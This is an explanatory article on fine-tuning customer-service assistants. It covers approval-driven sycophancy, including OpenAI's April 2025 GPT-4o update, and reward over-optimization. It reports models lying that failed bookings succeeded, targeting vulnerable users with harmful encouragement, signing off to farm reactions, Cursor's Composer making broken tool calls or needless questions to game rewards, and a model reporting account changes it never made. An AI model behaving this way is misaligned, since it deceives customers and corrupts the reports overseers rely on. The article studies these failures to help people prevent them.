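Reinforcement learning generates new replies during training, but even large training systems rarely use only the latest version of the model to generate them, according to lecture slides from Harvard CS 2824. When live users supply the rewards, the company has to release new versions often to keep the feedback current, which is one reason the programming tool Cursor retrains its models so rapidly.

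### Small updates and forgetting

Changing all of a large model's weights takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model. A low-rank adapter takes less memory and storage. It keeps the original table of weights *W* fixed and learns a small correction, *PQ*, so the model uses *W* + *PQ*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *P* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *Q* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many as *W*.

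The retailer could keep one adapter for refunds and another for deliveries, and it could undo an update by unloading the adapter. But a small correction can't represent every change that full training can. Gao and colleagues used an adapter only for the judge that detects false statements, and changed all the weights of the assistant.

Both kinds of training can cause forgetting, in which a model gets worse at tasks its new examples don't cover. An assistant trained only on damage claims may start treating late returns as damage claims. The standard precaution is to mix old examples with the new. Tong and colleagues trained OneModel's service behaviour on 200,000 examples, of which 30% came from its earlier training and from general instructions. At the same ratio, a retailer with 7,000 new refund examples would add 3,000 earlier or general ones. Tong and colleagues don't compare this ratio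 with any other, so it is a starting point, not a proven optimum.

Information that changes often shouldn't go into the weights. Early versions of OneModel learned exchange rates and campaign rules during training, and the team couldn't update these facts without damaging other knowledge. They now put only lasting financial principles and service procedures into the weights and supply changing data through the input.

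### From imitation to reinforcement learning at ByteDance

OlaMind shows what each stage of training can add. ByteDance first had another model extract the reasoning and strategies behind conversations by its best human agents. The company trained a model to reproduce that reasoning and used general models to write matching replies, then fine-tuned on the best ones. The first round of reinforcement learning rewarded dialogue quality, compliance with policy and correct tool use. ByteDance then selected good replies from the resulting model, used them to fine-tune a general model, and ran a second round with penalties for excessive length, risky statements and hallucinations (false or unsupported statements).

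Some rewards came from checklists, each written for a particular message. When a user asked an account-recovery assistant whether closing an account would affect their shop, the checklist gave 5 points for transferring the question to the right service and deducted 2 for answering it directly.

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark with 3,000 cases on general service, 1,000 on business risks (such as promising something the platform can't guarantee), and 1,000 on hallucinations. The table gives results for their strongest base model, with policy compliance scored on a five-point scale.

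| Stage | Overall score | Policy compliance | Business risk | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.0 | 3.33 | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human replies only | 64.9 | 3.27 | 39.5% | 28.1% |
| First fine-tuning on selected replies | 71.1 | 3.43 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 4.15 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Second fine-tuning | 74.2 | 3.82 | 16.6% | 38.6% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 4.19 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

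Training the model to copy human replies made it worse than it was before training. Fine-tuning on selected replies raised the overall score but nearly doubled hallucinations, perhaps because ByteDance had improved those examples for dialogue quality rather than accuracy. Only the second round of reinforcement learning brought hallucinations below their original level. When ByteDance removed the specific penalty for hallucinations, the rate rose to 32.7% according to the paper's results table, but 27.7% according to its text.

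The benchmark gives OlaMind an advantage over outside models because its criteria also served as training rewards. The judge for service quality was also the same commercial model that ByteDance had trained, and it may score its own style of writing higher. Human experts ranked a sample of replies much as the judge did, which is some reassurance. OlaMind scored 83.6 overall to GPT-5.2's 70.6, but GPT-5.2 hallucinated less, at 16.5%. ByteDance drew the risk and hallucination cases from conversations with known problems, so the benchmark's rates for both are far above those in normal service. Daily checks after launch found business risks in fewer than 0.05% of replies and hallucinations in fewer than 10%.

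The live tests are better evidence. ByteDance randomly assigned equal numbers of users to its existing assistant and to OlaMind, in both community support and livestream support.

| Version and setting | Sessions | Resolution | Transfers to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning, community | 5,000 | +11.79% | −2.55% |
| Second reinforcement learning, community | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
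| First fine-tuning, livestream | 17,600 | +8.10% | −1.88% |
| Second reinforcement learning, livestream | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

All four p-values were below 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. In further tests on 14 kinds of request, resolutions rose for every kind, though transfers also rose slightly for two.

The size of the gains is unclear because Gao and colleagues don't give the original rates or say whether the changes are relative. A rise of 28.92% from a starting rate of 40% would give 52% if relative, or 69% if measured in percentage points. Sessions count as resolved only if the user marked them so, which leaves out the views of users who marked nothing. It is also unclear which base model Gao and colleagues used in the live tests, because they reported identical live results in a January 2026 version of the paper, where the headline benchmark score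 of 78.7 came from a different base model.

### One model for a whole workflow

Ant International trained OneModel to replace a chain of more than six specialised models that planned each step, searched for documents, wrote a reply and reviewed it. OneModel does most of this itself, though it still receives current data and can use tools. The company trained it first on financial knowledge, then on service procedures, and finally used reinforcement learning to train it on whole conversations with 3,000 simulated customer profiles.

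In a live comparison lasting several weeks, the share of enquiries resolved without human staff rose from 64.3% to 83.3%, and the time to answer fell from 18.7 seconds to 8. Tong and colleagues report neither the number of conversations nor a margin of error. The training and the whole structure of the assistant changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much the training contributed.

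Another result from Tong and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from the new structure. They report a peak resolution rate of 90.75% for OneModel, against 87.55% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those general models ran in a similarly simple system, training added about three percentage points, but the researchers don't describe the comparison in enough detail to be sure.

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller version's score for service quality from 81.4 to 95.1, but the same score was used as the training reward and the test, so an increase was almost guaranteed. Experts found the simulated customers nearly as human-like as real people (95.8% against 96.7%), yet their satisfaction was almost unrelated to that of real customers. They were also more patient, asking for a person in 1.7% of conversations, compared with about 10% for real customers. A model trained with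 them therefore gets little practice with angry customers.

Noisy labels from human reviewers also made OneModel worse. The team began using its reward model to find and correct doubtful labels, and found that a weaker reward model trained on the cleaned data beat larger ones trained on the raw labels. They had to treat compliance failures as a veto, because ordinary reinforcement learning had made the assistant more likely to agree with customers' mistakes.

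The single model is harder to repair because engineers can no longer see exactly which part failed. Tong and colleagues accept this difficulty in exchange for better results.

### Fin's own figures

Fin's answering models have served far more customers than most research systems, but the published results come from the company that sells them. According to VentureBeat, Fin Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of customer issues, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each managed 71.1%. Apex also answered 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, hallucinated 65% less than Sonnet 4.6, and cost about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models. Fin elsewhere describes its lead over the 71.1% models as 2.8%, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is two percentage points.

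Intercom gave no sample size, margin of error or split between confirmed and assumed resolutions. It also declined to name the base model, and at launch Apex handled only English conversations by chat and email, according to the company's *Announcing Fin Apex*.

Speed complicates the comparison. In Bronsdon's (2026) interview *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, Intercom's AI chief, Fergal Reid, said that slower replies can raise the resolution rate, possibly because customers think the assistant has done more work. If so, Apex's speed may have lowered its resolution rate. Reid also expects the ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions to stay roughly constant when the model changes, so buyers can check for a shift in that ratio. If assumed resolutions rise much faster than confirmed ones, more customers may be giving up.

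Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Confirmed resolutions are better evidence, but Fin gives no starting rate, sample size or test design. If the 8.6% is a relative increase and 30% of conversations previously ended in a confirmed resolution, the new share would be 32.6%. Fin changed both the base model and the training data, so the gain can't be credited to training alone. Fin itself credits part of the improvement to a stronger base model, although Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, had told VentureBeat that the initial training of base models was becoming a commodity.

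### When training is worth the cost

Training has the clearest advantage on narrow, frequent tasks where speed and cost matter. Reid roughly recalls that Intercom was spending about $250,000 a month to have GPT-4.1 rewrite customers' questions for search. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion weights took over the task and saved almost all of that.

The advantage in accuracy over a strong general model is usually smaller. Ant International gave several models the exam that its own service staff take. Before training, a model with 8 billion weights scored 49 without documents and 82 with them. After training, it scored 92 without documents, about the same as a model with 235 billion weights that could consult them. Supplying documents to the untrained model therefore brought most of the improvement that training did.

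A gain of two percentage points is worth more to a large supplier than to a single shop. Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so two points amount to about 40,000 conversations a week. For the retailer, they would amount to 1,200 a month. If each of those saved $5 of staff time, the benefit would be $6,000 a month, which might pay for a small adapter but not for a research team. Thomson Reuters estimates that the final training run for its large model cost less than $450,000, but the whole development cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure the company can reuse.

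Training is also a poor choice for facts that change, for faults in search, and for rare failures with few examples. Reid attributes most of the rise in Fin's resolution rate, from 30% to nearly 70%, to better search, ranking and rewriting of questions rather than to the main language model. hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model* recommends considering training only if software can verify a correct answer and the model scores above 0 and below 100 on the test. The first condition fits refund decisions well, but it is strict for customer service, where tone and judgement also matter.

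Before training, the retailer should run the strongest general model it can afford on its fixed test set, using the corrected page and instructions. If that model handles all twenty damage claims correctly, renting it may be cheaper than training and maintaining another. If it fails, or is too slow or expensive, the checked examples are a good basis for training. The retailer should keep these examples even after training succeeds, because it will need them again when a better base model comes out.

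## How training on approval produces flattery

DPO, KTO and reinforcement learning all make highly rated replies more common, whether or not those replies are correct. If the ratings measure how much customers like a reply, training can push the model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that make its replies less accurate or work against the users' interests. A shop's assistant is less likely to compliment customers than to offer a refund the policy forbids, make a promise the company can't keep, or agree with a customer who has misread the terms.

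### From a mild preference to a habit

Suppose a customer of the retailer changes their mind on day 50 and asks for their money back. Before training, the assistant correctly refuses 70% of the time and wrongly grants the refund 30% of the time. Customers' approval gives the refusal a reward of 0.4 and the refund a reward of 1.0. Suppose also that approval is the only reward, so nothing counts against breaking the policy. The formula for the best possible solution multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β), which gives

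P(wrong refund) = 0.3 exp(1.0/β) / [0.3 exp(1.0/β) + 0.7 exp(0.4/β)].

The assistant wrongly grants the refund 44% of the time when β = 1, 59% when β = 0.5, and over 99% when β = 0.1.

Even a weak customer preference can cause this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.6 means people prefer the refund in only 65% of comparisons. Training doesn't reproduce that 65:35 split, because the higher-scoring reply gets a higher reward every time the model writes it.

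Most companies combine several rewards, and the outcome depends on the balance between them. If the retailer adds a reward of 0.8 for following the policy, the refusal scores 1.2 against 1.0 for the refund. With β = 0.1, wrong refunds fall to about 5%. If a later update halves the policy reward to 0.4, the refusal scores 0.8 and wrong refunds rise to 76%, although the reward for pleasing customers hasn't changed.

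### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. |
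| Testing | Offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in a live comparison (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to all users over two days. |
| 27 April | After a weekend of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late at night to limit the harm. |
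| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
| 2 May | OpenAI published its longer explanation. |

The new version did more than praise people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the new thumbs signal, had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the rewards or separate results for each change,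 so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

Before launch, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease against good results from users. It went with the user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several default personalities.

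A company that compares two versions by customer ratings can make the same mistake. If the retailer's new version grants more forbidden refunds, its ratings will probably rise, and the retailer would release it based on the comparison. The retailer therefore needs a second measure that doesn't depend on customers' approval, such as the share of late refunds that the policy allowed. It should apply that measure to the finished update, because changes that passed when tested separately may fail once they are combined.

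### Meta's Love reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a reply. Users add this heart, called a Love reaction, to about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. It then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion weights, changing only how much this prediction counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

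| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both trained versions. The changes in Love reactions come from a live test in which each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Love reactions are rare, so the 28% rise amounts to about 280 more per million replies. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model, not from the users in the test.

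People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The aggressive version therefore learned to sign off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

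Han and colleagues reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it didn't repeat itself in this way. But its goodbyes almost tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They also write in the introduction that Love reactions rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held steady, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% loss.

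The reward model predicted Love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. However, it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised valid refusals because few users give a Love reaction to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

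A shop's assistant has to refuse people every day, so this bias would do more harm there than in a general chatbot. The retailer could limit the damage by comparing approval only among replies that reach the same correct decision. Ratings would then favour a kind, clear refusal over a curt one, but could never favour a refund over a correct refusal. Han and colleagues suggest a related remedy for the goodbyes, rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is already high.

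### Experiments with simulated users

Several months before these two cases became public, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training on ratings could teach a model to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model with KTO, using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

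The booking conversations are closest to customer service. The booking tool failed, but the simulated customer couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. After a few rounds of training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied how many users would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them in habits such as drug use and gave everyone else sensible advice.

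This kind of targeting would be hard to find in an ordinary audit. Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers can talk the assistant into a forbidden refund. A random sample of 400 conversations would include about eight with these customers. If the assistant mishandled all eight, the share of conversations handled correctly would fall by two percentage points, less than the audit's margin of error of about four points. The retailer should therefore take an extra sample of conversations in which the customer pleaded, threatened to leave or asked again after a refusal.

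Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Mixing in public datasets of safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations it stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk customers out of booking, which the filter tended to miss. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in badly affected models.

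The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of the four settings unrealistic. Their results show what training on such feedback can do, but they don't measure how often real customers give it. The booking result probably applies best to real deployments, because real customers can't see an assistant's tool calls either. The retailer should reward a message such as "I've refunded you in full" only if the payment record confirms it.

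### When training amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition under which training on a reward makes a model agree with false claims more often. Let *p* be the probability that the reference model agrees with a particular false claim. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*R*/β) over its agreeing replies, *m*₀ the same average over its correcting replies, and *Z* the average over all of them. After training to the optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

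*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

(The paper's β is the inverse of the β here.) Agreement therefore rises whenever *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. For the day-50 refund with β = 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 0.21 × 5.16 / 3.77 = 0.29, from 30% to 59%.

Very light training favors whichever kind of reply has the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose nine out of ten wrong refunds score 0.2, and the tenth comes with an effusive apology and scores 1.5. Their average is 0.33, below the refusal's 0.4, so very light training makes wrong refunds slightly rarer. Stronger training, with β = 0.1, makes them almost certain. A company that checks a reward model should therefore read the highest-scoring replies as well as compare averages.

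Shapira and colleagues also argue that amplification nearly disappears when the reference model is confident of the right answer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. This is true only if training is fairly light. If the assistant wrongly granted the day-50 refund 1% of the time before training, lighter training (β = 0.5) would raise the rate to 3%, while heavier training (β = 0.1) would raise it to 80%.

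They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had stated or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates led to more agreement. On the others it led to less, so optimising a reward can also make a model more truthful. The retailer could run the same check before training by scoring replies that correctly refuse a refund against replies to the same messages that wrongly grant one.

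The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max[0, β log(*m*₁/*m*₀)].

For the day-50 refund, this equals 0.6, the gap between the two rewards, for any value of β. The wrong refund then stays at 30%, so the penalty prevents an increase but doesn't correct the original error.

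Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Refund decisions suit the method better than most conversations because the order record usually shows whether the claim qualifies. Without such a record to check, the penalty would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with true claims, such as that the lamp arrived cracked.

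The researchers suspect that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, because people favour answers that share their misconceptions. Customers always rate replies to their own messages, whereas a human agent choosing between two drafts is judging a reply to someone else. The researchers did not test this idea in the paper, but it is a reason to rely on staff rather than customers when the two disagree about the policy.

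### Where the tendency comes from

In the refund example, the assistant was already wrong 30% of the time before anyone trained it on approval. Several studies have looked for the source of this earlier tendency in open models, whose developers publish copies saved at different stages of training (checkpoints).

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 families of related model versions. They asked whether an action was morally wrong, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and then had the user disagree. In most cases the model already gave way before post-training, the later stages that turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Post-training then strengthened or weakened this tendency, typically by about 11 percentage points. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 points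 at the end of the first training stage, and by 59 points soon after the developers introduced data that included instructions.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using three models and three tests. After supervised fine-tuning alone, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, many of the fine-tuning examples came from other language models that had been trained on preferences, so the fine-tuned models may have copied habits that approval had produced in those models.

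So removing customer ratings from training wouldn't be enough for the retailer. If its human agents sometimes grant a refund the policy forbids to end an argument, and it fine-tunes the assistant on their approved replies, the assistant will learn to do the same. The retailer should check those replies against the policy as carefully as it checks ratings.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes more sycophancy to post-training. The study tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. A wrong claim placed before the question swayed every model, including those with no post-training. But models rarely dropped an answer they had already given just because the user objected, until post-training made them do so. These results may differ from Huang and Cai's because Yao and colleagues let each model give its own answer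 first. Either way, a customer who opens with "I'm entitled to a refund" and one who objects after a refusal may expose different weaknesses, so a test set should include both.

Raters may also favor flattery less than they do in the refund example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human preferences. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but the margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. The researchers found two other sources of flattery that matter to companies.

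One source of flattery is the criteria given to a model judge. When the researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when trained on criteria favouring the opposite values. If the retailer asks a judge to reward empathy, the criteria should also require replies to apply the refund policy.

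The other source requires no training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A note that a customer has been loyal for ten years might similarly make an assistant more likely to agree to refunds it should refuse. The retailer can test this by sending the same request with and without the note.

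Post-training also largely determines which questions a model can be swayed on. Huang and Cai took the 20% of their questions on which Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, was easiest to sway. Results from an earlier checkpoint in its training predicted 90% of these questions. Results from a different model built from the same base predicted only 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Test conversations with difficult customers that exposed the old model's weaknesses may therefore miss those of its replacement, even if both models share a base.

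### Refunds, promises and agreement

Customer service tests of existing models show why customers' acceptance is a poor guide to quality. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,500 simulated complaints built from public conversations between customers and companies. The models often offered compensation before identifying what had gone wrong.

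In the retail cases, Qwen3-32B offered 63% more compensation on average than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Simulated customers accepted its solutions in 94% of cases, compared with 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a model judge rated its handling lower, at 3.30 out of 5 compared with 3.68. A company that chose by acceptance rate would have picked the model that cost it more in compensation and handled complaints worse. The study doesn't show that approval training caused the higher offers.

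Ng and colleagues gave four models a written procedure. Handling scores improved for all four, but compensation fell for only two and rose for the other two. The retailer would need to control spending separately, for example by having the refund tool reject any refund the order record doesn't support.

An assistant that gives in to users in conversation may still act correctly. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer service assistants that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers in a separate quiz. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when users claimed to have authority. Ministral 8B reported changes it hadn't made. A test has to examine both the conversation and the record of tool calls, because each can contain failures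 that the other doesn't show.

The same researchers measured whether models could tell a valid correction from a false one. If *H* is the share of valid challenges that a model accepts and *F* is the share of false ones, its sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives way to 80% of customers who are right and 40% of those who are wrong. A stricter instruction lowers these figures to 60% and 20%. Wrong concessions have halved, but *d*′ is about 1.1 both before and after, so the assistant is no better at telling the two groups apart. It has only become more stubborn, and it now turns away twice as many customers with valid claims.

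Basta and colleagues found much the same when they told models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and it improved sensitivity in only one. Citing a source the models couldn't check made five of the seven give way more readily, while more forceful wording had little effect. The retailer should therefore test any fix for flattery on customers with cracked lamps as well as on those who changed their minds on day 50.

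## How assistants learn to game business measures

Companies judge their assistants by ratings and by business measures, such as how many conversations end without a human agent, how long conversations last and how many count as resolved. Managers watch these measures because they usually improve when service does. But if training rewards one of them, the assistant can learn to improve it in ways that don't help customers.

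Suppose the retailer rewards the assistant for short conversations. At first the assistant stops repeating itself and no longer asks for an order number it already has, so conversations get shorter and customers benefit. Once it has cut this waste, the easiest way to shorten conversations further is to leave out useful information, such as how to return the lamp or when the refund will arrive. Conversations keep getting shorter, but the service gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

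### The curve and its peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model learns to game a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

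They described the gold score with two simple formulas. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain is

*d*(α − β*d*) when choosing the best-scoring of *n* replies, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) with reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. For the first method, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, choosing the best-scoring of 12 replies brings the largest true gain, about 0.62. Choosing the best-scoring of 1,400 brings no true gain, although that reply has a much higher score.

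A likely cause of the fall is that the reward model's errors become larger and less random on unfamiliar replies. Random errors alone wouldn't explain it. If the score were true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, half of every gain in score would be real and quality would never decline.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that starting point, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

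*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of replies didn't eliminate the problem.

Collecting fresh feedback helps only up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, with new preferences and a new reward model each time. Over-optimization shrank but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest round's. Old preference pairs are therefore worth keeping for training reward models, even if they are too dated for training the assistant directly. Restarting each round from the original model was also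 safer than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

More feedback allows only slightly stronger training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developers allow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log *M* from 6.4 to 12.6. With 500 times as much feedback, the useful divergence therefore only doubles, and the best possible gain rises by about 40%.

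Their experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and this formula fitted the results well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

A flawed measure doesn't always make the assistant worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every reply too high by the same amount. It still ranks the replies correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The danger comes from errors that favour particular kinds of reply. The retailer can look for them by saving several versions of the assistant during training and having reviewers check each version's refund decisions. If the reward keeps rising after the share of correct decisions has peaked, training has gone too far.

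### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor can collect feedback and retrain Composer, its code-editing model, several times a day, while most support teams would need weeks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours, so Composer learns almost entirely from feedback on its current behaviour.

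In live comparisons, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points.

They also describe two ways in which Composer gamed the reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, an attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

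In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This exploit was harder to spot than the first because a good programmer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward before the editing rate collapsed. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the adjustment.

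The retailer could easily create the first loophole by leaving conversations with failed refund calls out of training because a time-out isn't the assistant's fault. The assistant could then avoid a penalty by sending the refund tool a malformed request. Keeta's practice of not training on failures caused by broken tools is sensible, but it depends on checking that the assistant didn't cause the failure.

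### Whether real users stop the cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will complain or undo the model's edit, so each attempt at cheating alerts developers to a problem.

This is plausible for programming, where users can often run the code and generally react within an hour. But the argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: "If our reward truly captures what users want". Both exploits arose because the reward failed to do this, and it was monitoring rather than the reward that revealed the needless questions.

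The argument fails when users can't recognise a bad answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. No users took part in the study, but a client without legal training might well have preferred the longer, more confident answers.

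The retailer's customers face the same difficulty with claims they can't check yet. Refunds take five working days, but a customer will probably react better to a promise of 24 hours. If the retailer updated its assistant every five hours, it could release four new versions before that customer had any reason to complain, and each version might make the false promise more often.

Customers are also unlikely to report an error that benefits them, such as a forbidden refund.

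Unlike simulated training, live training also exposes real people to each exploit before anyone fixes it. But models cheat in simulated training too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which a later model had to rebuild deleted features of a program. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Automated monitoring caught both. A company therefore needs to inspect its model's behavior in both kinds of training.

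### Meta's twelfth version

Meta has published an unusually detailed record of over-optimization in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

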